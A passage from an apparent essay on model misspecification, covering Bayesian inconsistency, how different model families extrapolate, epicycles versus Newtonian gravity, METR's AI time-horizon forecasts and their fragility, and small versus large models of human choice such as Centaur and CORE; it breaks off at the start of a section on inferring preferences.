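*Bayesian inference* is the standard way to do this. The learner gives each candidate model a starting probability, multiplies it by the probability that the model assigned to the data, and rescales the results to sum to one. If the quadratic is one of the candidates and the rest of the model is right, the quadratic's probability approaches one as readings accumulate.

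A wrong assumption about noise can lead Bayesian inference to favour needlessly complicated models. In Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, every candidate model assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere, but in the data it varied between cases. As data were added, the probability moved to models with more and more parameters, whereas a sound method should settle on the model that predicts best. One reason this can happen is that a blend of many complicated curves can imitate uneven noise, which no single candidate can do. Complicated models then gain probability for a reason that has little to do with the shape of the true relation.

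Grünwald and van Ommen address the problem by raising each model's probability for the data to a power between zero and one, called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, a thousand readings count for as much as a hundred normally would. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses the rate from the data, and they call its results on their examples quite encouraging. It makes the learner more cautious, but the models still don't allow for noise that varies.

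So the reader's objection is right only if the list of candidates is rich enough in every respect. Solomonoff's predictor meets this condition for any computable process, but nobody can run it.

### How different families continue

Different kinds of model can agree closely within the range of their training data but make very different predictions outside it. The table shows what several of them would predict at x = 10 after training on readings of y = x² for x between 0 and 2. The true value is 100.

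| Model | What it does beyond the data | Prediction at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Keeps the same slope | 19.3 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial through ten readings with errors of 0.1 | Swings away steeply | Typically off by more than 10 billion |
| Decision tree | Repeats its last value | 3.8 |
| Gaussian process with common settings | Returns to the average | 1.3 |
| ReLU network | Continues in a straight line | About 36 |

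A decision tree sorts inputs into groups with yes-or-no questions and predicts the average outcome in each group. If its last question is whether x is above 1.9, it makes the same prediction for 2, 10 and a million. A Gaussian process's predictions depend mostly on the nearest readings, whose influence fades with distance. Far from the data, the predictions return to the model's starting guess, here the average of the readings. Its uncertainty estimate also grows there, which gives the user some warning.

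ReLU networks are neural networks whose units pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces, so in this example the function eventually becomes a single straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that simple ReLU networks trained by gradient descent approach a linear function along any direction leading away from the origin. The gap between the network and that linear function shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance travelled. The figure of 36 applies to a network that has learned the parabola's slope of 4 at the edge of the data.

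*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) finds that a deep network's predictions often drift towards a constant as its inputs become less familiar, whereas many researchers believe that such networks make wild guesses with high confidence. The constant is close to the best guess someone could make without seeing the input. For example, if 70% of a classifier's training photographs show cats, it might drift towards giving every unfamiliar photograph a 70% chance of showing a cat.

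A network's output can't both continue in a straight line and settle on a constant unless the line is flat, but the two papers may be describing different kinds of unfamiliar input. A number such as x can grow without limit, while a badly blurred photograph has pixels with ordinary brightness values in an unusual arrangement.

Outside its data, a model whose predictions drift to a constant is safer than a polynomial, whose predictions diverge, but it can still be dangerous. If a car's model had no training data from ice and predicted an average stopping distance there, the car would brake too late.

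Each continuation in the table comes from the model's inductive bias, not from the data, which are nearly the same for every model. A model therefore extrapolates well only if its bias suits the problem, whether by chance or by design. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* proposes that networks can extrapolate when people build the right non-linear steps into their structure or inputs. For instance, finding the shortest route between two towns requires adding up distances and picking the smallest total. A network with "pick the smallest" built in only has to learn the addition, which is linear.

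The same approach works on the parabola. Taking the logarithm of both quantities turns y = x² into log y = 2 log x, which is a straight line. Readings between 0 and 1 (leaving out zero itself) then give the same line as readings between 1 and 2, and both predict exactly 9 at x = 3. The model still has only a slope and an intercept, but with these variables it is well specified. Someone had to think of taking logarithms, but the check on the two halves of the data would have shown that the idea worked.

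### Epicycles and gravity

In the second century, Ptolemy wrongly described each planet as moving around a small circle, the *epicycle*, whose centre moved around a larger one. With enough circles of suitable sizes and speeds, this method can approximate any smooth, repeating path. Ptolemy's model fitted the observed positions fairly well, and because the planets' motions nearly repeat, astronomers could also use it to predict positions many years ahead.

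Epicycles were much less useful for predicting anything new. Ptolemy needed a separate set of circles for each planet, so someone who knew all the numbers for Mars and Jupiter would still have had to work out a new set from scratch for a newly discovered planet. The circles also gave no way to predict the path of a thrown stone or a spacecraft.

In Newton's theory, every body pulls every other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and by the 1840s it had clearly strayed from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that Newton's law was right and that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet had to be. In September 1846, Johann Galle looked there with a telescope and found Neptune within about one degree of the predicted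 position.

An astronomer who used epicycles could have fitted the irregularities in Uranus's orbit by adding another circle, but nobody would have been able to use that circle to predict where to find Neptune.

Le Verrier later found a similar problem with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and the pull of the other planets doesn't account for all this movement. The unexplained part is about 43 arcseconds a century, so it would take over 4,000 years to add up to the width of the full moon. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades and found nothing.

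In 1915, Albert Einstein explained the difference with general relativity. According to that theory, the closest point of an orbit moves forward on each circuit by an extra angle of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit and e measures how stretched it is. This adds up to 43 arcseconds a century for Mercury, 3.8 for Earth and less than a thousandth of an arcsecond for Neptune. The formula therefore also shows where Newton's theory is safe to use. Its errors are tiny when gravity is weak and objects move much more slowly than light, and they become large near a black hole.

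Simplicity alone doesn't explain why Newton's theory extrapolated so much better than models built from circles, since two circles for one planet are also a short description. It would also be hard to argue that Newton's advantage was a closer fit to the planets' motions, because adding circles can always improve the fit.

One advantage of Newton's theory was that it used a single law for everything. The law had already worked for the Moon, comets and falling stones before anyone applied it to Uranus. The theory's masses and distances also referred to real things that people could look for. Astronomers had the flexibility to propose another planet, but each proposal could fail, as Vulcan did. Finally, the effects Newton left out are small throughout the solar system, whereas the straight line leaves out a term that grows with the square of the distance from its data.

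A wrong theory of intelligence could extrapolate for similar reasons. Researchers would have more reason to trust it if the numbers they fitted to one kind of mind also worked for another. Predicting behaviour they have already observed isn't enough, and the same problem arises with a transformer trained on orbits.

### How fast AI is improving

People extrapolate the best-known trend in AI without a theory like Newton's. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, introduced the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

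In January 2026, METR published revised estimates. The longest horizon was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. METR also estimated how many days the horizon had taken to double, using models from three overlapping periods. If the doubling time is T days and stays the same, the horizon at the end of 2027, 767 days after the release of Opus 4.5, will be

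320 minutes × 2^(767/T)

| Models used | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | About 2,150 hours, or a working year |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | About 310 hours, or nearly two months of work |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | About 80 hours, or two weeks of work |

All three forecasts assume exponential growth from the same starting point, but the highest is 27 times the lowest. That starting point is also uncertain, because METR's range for Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes.

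If one steady exponential described the whole period, each stretch of years would give about the same doubling time. The differences here resemble those between the two halves of the parabola and suggest that growth sped up. However, part of the change comes from changes to the tasks. In the January update, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

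*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits an exponential to the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, and extends it to the end of 2030. The fit uses only the 10 models with "gpt" in their names, out of 32 in METR's data. It leaves out every Claude model, including the ones that later set METR's records.

### The curve inside each estimate

Each time horizon itself comes from fitting a model. METR assumes that an AI system's chance of success falls with task length along a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% and ends near zero. The horizon h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and a second parameter, β, sets how steeply the curve falls.

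On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in this procedure. A penalty on β had made the curves slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. If the horizon of Opus 4.5 fell by the full 20%, each forecast in the table would also fall by 20%, which is small compared with the differences between the forecasts. Poleg's chart, which uses a later file of METR's results, shows doubling times of about 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023.

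Later that month, METR described a stranger problem with the curve. It had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 11 hours and 59 minutes. When the researchers changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which was better than its real result, the estimate fell to nine hours.

This happens because the logistic curve is misspecified. AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, but a steep logistic curve makes such failures almost impossible. Including them in the data therefore makes the fitted curve shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. Removing them makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

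METR tried several other curves, and reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The choice of tasks mattered even more. When METR left out the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few of them. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks.

Opus 4.6 was also close to the limit of what the tasks could measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's range for the model's horizon was 5 to 66 hours, and concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. The result doesn't settle which trend is right, because the doubling times in the table implied horizons of about 9, 8 and 7 hours by the model's release in February 2026, all within that range.

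### Other curves through the same points

A trend can also be exponential at first and then level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

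The better fit is weak evidence, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. Their curve has three parameters, one more than the exponential. They also fitted it by minimising errors in minutes, the same measure they used to score both curves, whereas METR fitted the exponential by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon. They present their curve as a plausible alternative and don't claim it is a reliable forecast.

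The S-curve soon failed as a forecast. A curve of this type reaches half its maximum height at its inflection point. METR originally estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. A curve that passes close to both, with its inflection point between them, has a ceiling of roughly three to five hours. By May 2026, METR had measured Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours.

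METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why the ceiling is so hard to estimate. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. For example, if two S-curves have the same early growth rate and reach one hour on the same day, they differ by at most about 1% before that day, even if one has a ceiling of 100 hours and the other 10,000. METR's measurements are far too noisy to tell them apart.

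Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which an AI system's ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for training it to reason step by step. When one technology levels off, another can take over, so overall ability can look exponential for as long as breakthroughs keep coming. In their fit, the basic models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

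The most recent evidence counts somewhat against that date. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article. This isn't a clean test, though, because a new set of tasks can change the measured trend, as METR's January update showed.

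Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, though they don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. They estimate the relation between difficulty and length from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. An improvement from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold.

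This might explain part of the fast trend since 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about six minutes, and the best models passed 30 minutes within a year. If the range between those horizons was unusually easy to cross, people who extend the trend may be mistaking a quirk of the scale for a lasting rate of progress. Nguyen and Fithian's new estimates predict held-out results better than METR's method does, so their scale is probably closer to the right variable, much as the logarithm was for the parabola.

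### What might change the trend

A theory of what drives AI progress would help forecasters choose between these curves, but the causes proposed so far support opposite predictions. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast growth came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets, developers can no longer expand it so quickly, and growth should slow in 2026 or 2027.

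AI systems may also speed up the research that produces their successors. METR examined internal data at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), on the company's own index of test results. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain and noted that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

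The forecasts for 2027 also concern only the kind of task that METR uses. Its tasks are self-contained and a program can score most of them, unlike much real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam examines records of how researchers use AI inside two companies. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards. Extrapolations from METR's earlier results gave horizons 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Some gap was predictable, because METR's testers lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day. Naam says the expected gap was up to tenfold, so this doesn't seem to explain all of it.

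METR's November update includes some tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, AI systems had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

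## Do small models predict people as well as large ones?

A short theory of human behaviour is easier to test than a trend in AI progress, because psychologists have recorded millions of human choices in controlled experiments. The models they fit to those choices range from formulas with a few parameters to a neural network with 70 billion. If the small models predict as well as the large ones, human behaviour has a fairly compact description, at least in the laboratory.

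### Shepard's law

The best candidate for a law of cognition concerns how people and animals respond to things that resemble something they know. Someone who fell ill after eating a dark red berry will probably avoid a slightly lighter one but may try a yellow one. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed that the probability of responding to a new stimulus as one does to a familiar one is approximately

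g(d) = e^(−kd)

where d is the psychological distance between the two stimuli and k sets how quickly the probability falls. If it is a half at a distance of 1, it is a quarter at 2 and an eighth at 3.

Psychologists estimate the distances from behaviour by arranging the stimuli as points on a map, so that people respond most similarly to points that are close together. This method assumes only that responses become less alike as distance grows, so the exponential shape came from the data. The rule for measuring distance depends on whether people perceive the dimensions together or separately. People perceive brightness and saturation together, so two colours that differ by 3 units in brightness and 4 in saturation are 5 units apart, as in ordinary geometry. People perceive size and tilt separately, so the differences are added, and two shapes that differ by 3 units in size and 4 in tilt are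 7 units apart.

Shepard also derived the curve from a problem that any learner faces. In this derivation, the learner assumes that the berry belongs to some region of the map where everything has the same consequence, but doesn't know the region's location, size or shape (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990, *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*).

Suppose the map is a line and the region has width s. If the berry is equally likely to be anywhere in the region, the chance that the region also covers a point at distance d is 1 − d/s, or zero if d is larger than s. For a single width, this chance falls in a straight line until it reaches zero. But if the learner considers widths of 1, 2 and 4 equally likely, the average chance is 0.42 at a distance of 1, 0.17 at 2 and 0.08 at 3. Each step leaves between 40% and 50% of the previous chance, which is close to an exponential. The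 curve is exactly e^(−kd) if the widths have the probability density k²s·e^(−ks), and many other densities give a similar curve.

The law has held up well. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* found the same curve in honeybees that had learned where to find a reward relative to a landmark. Most tests on people had used small sets of simple stimuli, but *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) confirmed the law with natural images and 2,406 American participants.

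The law covers less than its name suggests, though. The exponential describes a learner who has seen only one example. As Shepard and Kannappan explain, someone who tries more berries should gradually replace the curve with the true boundary between good and bad ones. The law also needs the map. For 100 colours on a flat map, 200 coordinates and one value of k predict how people will treat all 4,950 pairs, but the formula gives no coordinates for a colour that nobody has tested. Some theorists have replaced the map with the length of the shortest program that turns one item into the other. This extends the law to things like sentences, but the length, like Kolmogorov complexity, is uncomputable.

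### From prospect theory to tiny networks

Economists and psychologists have looked for similar formulas for choices between gambles. The best known is *prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. It combines the two theories that Cueva compared, since it bends both the value of money and the probabilities, and it also gives losses more weight than gains. In the 1992 version, the value of an amount x is

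v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and −2.25·(−x)^0.88 for losses

The weight that a probability p receives is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 1% chance of winning counts as about 5.5%, which helps to explain why people buy lottery tickets. On a coin toss that might lose them $100, the formula implies that people will want a possible win of about $274 before they accept. The theory has five parameters in all, because the powers for gains and losses could differ but happened to come out the same.

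For decades, researchers proposed rivals to prospect theory and tested them on small sets of gambles. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected choices on about 13,000 problems and trained a neural network on them. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) recounts that the network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. The network also recovered prospect theory's S-shaped value curve without being given it. People's choices depended on context in ways that no fixed pair of curves could describe. Peterson and colleagues therefore built a more readable model that blends two value curves and two probability curves differently for different problems, and it predicted nearly as well as the unrestricted network. The large model thus led to a better small one, though the new model is longer than prospect theory.

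In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar used very small recurrent networks to predict the choices of individual people and animals in six well-studied tasks that involve learning from rewards. Recurrent networks process a sequence of choices and rewards one step at a time and carry a few numbers forward as memory. These networks had only one to four units, each storing one number, yet they often predicted choices better than classical models did and about as well as larger networks. A network with two units has only a few dozen parameters, and a researcher can plot how each possible outcome changes its memory.

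However, they fitted each of these networks to a single task. Predicting behaviour in a hundred tasks might therefore require a hundred networks, much as Ptolemy needed separate circles for each planet.

### Centaur

Centaur, also published in *Nature* in 2025, was an attempt to cover many tasks with one model. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments written out as text. It contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people. The further training adjusted only an *adapter*, a set of extra parameters making up about 0.15% of the total.

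Centaur predicted new participants better than specialised cognitive models in nearly every experiment the team compared. In one of these, the two-step task, people choose a spaceship that usually flies to a particular planet, and then choose an alien there who may have treasure. When the team changed the story from spaceships to magic carpets, Centaur's loss per choice was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a five-parameter model of learning. This means that Centaur typically gave the option a person chose a probability of 60%, while the five-parameter model gave it 54%. A coin toss would give it 50%. The improvement over the five-parameter model is fairly small, given that Centaur has 14 billion times as many parameters.

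### A memory in three equations

*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, October 2026) presented a much smaller general model, COntextual Retrieval and Encoding (CORE). It has 452,608 parameters, about one for every 155,000 in Centaur. It combines several old ideas from psychology, including the ideas that people learn from surprises and that memories fade.

CORE reads the text of an experimental session as a sequence of phonemes, the sounds that make up spoken words. It turns each phoneme into 128 numbers, passes them through six layers of memory, and gives a probability for each button the participant could press next. Each memory works as follows:

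vₜ = xₜ − Hₜ₋₁ · diag(αₜ) · kₜ

Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ · diag(αₜ) + diag(βₜ) · vₜkₜᵀ

yₜ = Hₜqₜ

- H is the memory, a square table of numbers that starts each session empty. The subscript t counts the steps.
- x is the current input, and k is its *key*, which works like an address in the memory.
- α holds the forgetting factors, which are between zero and one. The memory fades by these amounts at every step.
- v is the *prediction error*, the difference between the input and what the faded memory returns for that key.
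- β holds the learning rates, also between zero and one. They set how much of the error CORE writes to the memory.
- q is the *query*. It retrieves y, a sum in which stored values count more if their keys resemble the query.

Suppose CORE's memory is a single number, the payoff from a slot machine, and it starts at 40 points. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the memory fades to 36. If the machine then pays 60, the error is 24. With a learning rate of 0.25, CORE adds a quarter of that error, which brings the memory to 42. Without forgetting, the memory would have risen to 45.

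The keys, queries, forgetting factors and learning rates all depend on the input, so CORE can forget quickly in one context and slowly in another. It calculates them with tables of learned weights, which contain nearly 90% of its parameters. The equations fit on three lines, but they don't include the values of these weights.

### How well CORE predicts

Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to 7,036,442 choices from 137 experiments, then tested it on 597,873 choices from sessions they had held back. Its average loss per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.65 for Centaur. This means that CORE typically gave a probability of 64% to the button a person pressed, while Centaur gave it 52%. CORE did better in 47 of the 62 studies the experiments came from.

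The comparison isn't quite fair to Centaur. CORE had trained on other sessions of the same experiments, while Binz and Schulz don't report retraining Centaur, which was trained on the older Psych-101. The new collection, Psych-201, includes experiments that aren't in Psych-101. Binz and Schulz also rewrote all the transcripts, so even the experiments in both collections may be worded differently from the versions Centaur was trained on.

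A fairer comparison is with a transformer that has the same number of layers as CORE, which Binz and Schulz trained on the same sessions. Its loss was 329,043, and CORE's was lower in every study. The transformer read ordinary fragments of text instead of phonemes, but this explains only a small part of the gap, because switching CORE to the same fragments raised its loss by just 7,014. CORE's design therefore seems to suit these data much better than that of a small general-purpose network. The comparison still lacks a large language model trained on the same sessions.

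Binz and Schulz also report a score that works much like description length, because it penalises a model for its parameters as well as its errors. CORE scored 3,498,133 on the training data, of which 3,066,566 was error. The remaining 431,567 was the penalty for the fitted model, equivalent to about 78 kilobytes, or some 13,000 words of English. The version that read text fragments reduced the error by 162,515, but its extra parameters increased the penalty by 272,818, and it also predicted new sessions less well. These scores rely on a rough approximation, but they give an idea of how compact CORE is. Its description is far shorter than Centaur's and far longer than prospect theory's.

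Binz and Schulz removed the model's components one at a time to see which mattered. Using a single layer instead of six raised the loss on new sessions by 98,916. Removing forgetting raised it by 13,483, and storing raw inputs instead of prediction errors raised it by 4,423. Learning from prediction errors, one of psychology's best-known principles, therefore improved the loss by less than 2%. The single-layer model also had far fewer parameters, so its higher loss doesn't show how much of the six-layer model's advantage came from hierarchy and how much from size.

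### Simulated participants

A model can predict most choices well and still miss the effect that an experiment was about. Binz and Schulz therefore had CORE take part in the experiments and checked whether it produced the effects that the original papers reported. An AI pipeline wrote a simulator and an analysis program for each experiment. CORE reproduced 50 of 67 effects:

| Kind of experiment | Effects reproduced | Example of an effect CORE missed |
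|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 11 of 11 | None |
| Learning from rewards | 10 of 11 | People do better when they also see what the other option would have paid |
| Risk and delay | 9 of 13 | People take fewer risks in a context that encourages fear of losses |
| Planning | 4 of 6 | More intuitive instructions lead people to plan more |
| Learning functions and categories | 9 of 14 | People learn two rules better in separate blocks than mixed together |
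| Language and social judgement | 7 of 12 | People can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical |

Six of the 17 misses were in the right direction but too weak to count. Even random samples of the original participants reproduced some of these effects only 65% to 85% of the time.

Binz and Schulz think CORE did worst on language and social judgement because people use knowledge from outside the laboratory in those tasks. CORE was trained only on transcripts of experiments. People judge a sentence using years of experience with English, which no rule for updating memory can supply. This fits the view that a mind may have a short recipe even though what it knows takes a long description. It also suggests that the 137 experiments make small models look better than they would on a broader set of tasks, because most of them use slot machines and similar tasks that people can do without knowing much.

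CORE also has no mechanism for planning, which Binz and Schulz count among its main weaknesses. It has no long-term memory either, because the experiments typically last less than an hour and contain no information about what people remember weeks later.

### Experiments the models had not seen

Binz and Schulz tested CORE only on new sessions of experiments it had trained on, not on new kinds of experiment, where a misspecified model is most likely to fail. Work on larger models by Oh and Gobet suggests that this difference matters a lot.

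Oh and Gobet trained 14 language models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101 in much the same way as Centaur. Size made little difference on new participants in familiar experiments. Across the eight most directly comparable models, the loss ranged only from 0.509 to 0.537. With a large enough adapter, a model with 600 million parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur, which had a loss of 0.524.

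On 18 experiments that were not in Psych-101, the same eight models had losses from 0.788 to 1.033, and the largest in each family did best. Only three of the 14 models trained on Psych-101 beat a standard 14-billion-parameter model without that training. Training on human choices had taught the smaller models more about particular experiments than about people in general.

Oh and Gobet conclude that a model's size should depend on how far it has to generalise. That seems right, although they varied the number of participants and not the number of experiments. A small model trained on a wider range of experiments might do better. CORE, which is over a thousand times smaller than their 600-million-parameter model, would be interesting to test.

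Other researchers had suspected that models like Centaur just continue the pattern of button presses, without using the details of the experiment. Someone who has pressed the left button eight times will often press it again, whatever the payoffs. Oh and Gobet tested this by removing or replacing parts of the text given to their models. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance, averaged across 27 experiments. When Oh and Gobet replaced the stimuli and rewards with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than chance.

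The models therefore do use what participants saw. But the result doesn't show how much a person's past choices alone could predict, because models trained on complete transcripts may predict poorly when parts are missing. Training a model only on button presses would test that better.

### Prediction and explanation

Some critics think that none of these comparisons bears on how the mind works. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory has to rule something out. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, but Centaur could learn to predict such people given the data. They add that if Centaur's predictions failed, it would be hard to know what to conclude, because the fault could be in the training data, the method or any of 70 billion parameters, none of which is a claim about cognition.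 They also suspected that 500 million parameters might be enough to predict the data, and Oh and Gobet's results roughly support this for familiar experiments.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) argues that many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as birds and aeroplanes both fly. To illustrate this, the researchers let ordinary language models with no training on Psych-101 look up information about the two-step task. The best had a loss of about 0.54, close to Centaur's 0.51. The researchers call the comparison approximate, partly because they estimated probabilities from repeated answers. A more serious problem is that the models had information about the current trial's reward, which a participant learns only after choosing. When the researchers removed the reward information, the loss rose to 0.669 for one model and 0.688 for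 another, close to the 0.693 that tossing a coin would give. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary models can match Centaur, but the argument about mechanisms doesn't depend on it.

Oh and Gobet accept that their models explain nothing about how people choose. They propose using the models to estimate a *noise ceiling*, the best prediction any theory could achieve. If a network predicts certain choices much better than a theory does, the theory is missing something about those choices, and researchers can look for it. Peterson and colleagues used their network in roughly this way.

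CORE answers more of the criticism because it makes some claims about mechanism that could be false. For example, an association within one of its memories can only fade unless new input changes it. But the whole model has six layers of learned weights, so it might still imitate a person whose memories grew stronger with time. Binz and Schulz say that "CORE's principles are interpretable, but its computations are not". They hope to replace the learned weights with rules that have independent support.

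### When parsimony misleads

Whether CORE is simple depends on the definition of simplicity. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, distinguish a model with few meaningful components from a model that can fit few patterns of data. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, has many components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is simple only in the second sense. CORE is closer to the opposite, because it has a handful of principles but its 452,608 parameters let it fit a very wide range of behaviour.

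Dubova and colleagues find that simple models predict well when the assumptions behind them are reliable. In forecasting whether offenders will commit another crime, for example, there is little evidence that complex models predict better than ones with a few important variables. But leaving out a variable that matters can reverse a conclusion. They cite an analysis of LEGO sets in which the price rises with the recommended age, falls with it or is unrelated to it, depending on whether the model includes variables like the number and weight of the pieces.

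A wrong model can also lead researchers to collect the wrong data. Dubova and colleagues describe a simulation of scientists whose models were all wrong. Those who used their models to choose experiments ended up with worse theories than those who chose at random. Psychology may have this problem, because researchers who think only payoffs and probabilities matter tend to design gambles that differ in nothing else. The existing experiments could then make short formulas look better than they are. Psych-101 and Psych-201 contain data from those experiments, so even a very large model trained on them can't correct for this.

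### How much of choice is noise

Small and large models may also score alike because small models already capture most of what can be predicted. If people choose partly at random, even a perfect model of the mind will make many wrong predictions.

Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Random Exploration is Random*, using data from 1,392 people who played a game with two slot machines. After four instructed plays, players had either one or six free choices left. Exploring makes sense with six, because anything learned can improve later choices. People's first free choice was more variable in the longer games, and the researchers wanted to know whether that variation was random or followed a pattern that simple models miss.

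The standard model gives the probability of choosing machine *a* over machine *b* as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ΔR + αΔI + B)/η))

ΔR is the difference in average reward so far, ΔI records which machine the person knows less about, and B is a preference for one side of the screen. The α here is the value of new information, and η is the amount of noise. If η is small, people nearly always take the better option, and if it is large, they choose almost at random. (Programs that infer what people want often use a similar rule.)

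Luo and colleagues compared the standard model with seven neural networks on a scale where 0 means always guessing the overall frequencies and 1 means perfect prediction. The standard model scored 0.22 and the networks scored between 0.31 and 0.39. Some of what the standard model treats as noise therefore has a pattern. A recurrent network with two units scored 0.31, which gave it over half of the best network's improvement over the standard model.

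When given each player's identity, the networks still predicted first free choices better in short games (82% correct) than in long ones (76%). The gap also appeared in people's first game, and information from earlier games didn't close it. Luo and colleagues think people probably do make their choices more random when exploring is worthwhile.

Even the best network left about 60% of the original uncertainty unexplained, so noise could account for up to that much in this game. Similar scores from several networks don't prove they have reached a noise ceiling, because the networks may share a weakness. Oh and Gobet's models, for example, were all transformers trained in the same way. CORE's loss was 20% lower than that of a similar-sized transformer on the same data.

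Some causes of people's choices are also missing from the data. Luo and colleagues mention where people were looking, whether they were fidgeting and how bored they were, none of which they recorded. A model with that information might predict some of the choices that now look random.

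## Inferring what people want from a simple model of them

A formula that predicts people's choices well may still be wrong about what they want. This matters to economists who estimate what customers value, and to AI researchers who hope a machine can learn someone's goals by watching their behaviour. A wrong prediction is obvious once the person chooses, but nobody observes preferences directly, so a mistake about them can go unnoticed however much data researchers collect.

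### Iced tea and pavement tables

Steinhardt gives the example of a shop that sells iced tea and hot tea but doesn't record the temperature. Half the days are warm. On warm days 80% of customers buy iced tea, and on cold days 20% do. Over the year the two drinks sell equally well, so someone who fits a model without the temperature may conclude that customers don't care which they get, even though they have a strong preference every day. Steinhardt lists this as a likely distortion, in which fitting moves the values assigned to the options closer together so that random noise can account for the variation.

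The model may also attribute the effect to something that varies with the weather. If the shop puts tables on the pavement on warm days and records when it does, the best-fitting model will treat the tables as a reason to want iced tea. It will predict sales correctly as long as the tables go out only on warm days. An owner who believes the model and puts them out in January will expect 80% of customers to buy iced tea, but only 20% will.

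The January experiment would reveal this mistake. To meet Steinhardt's standard of accuracy across many situations, a model would have to be right about every part of a preference that affects what someone does in any of those situations.

### One choice, three explanations

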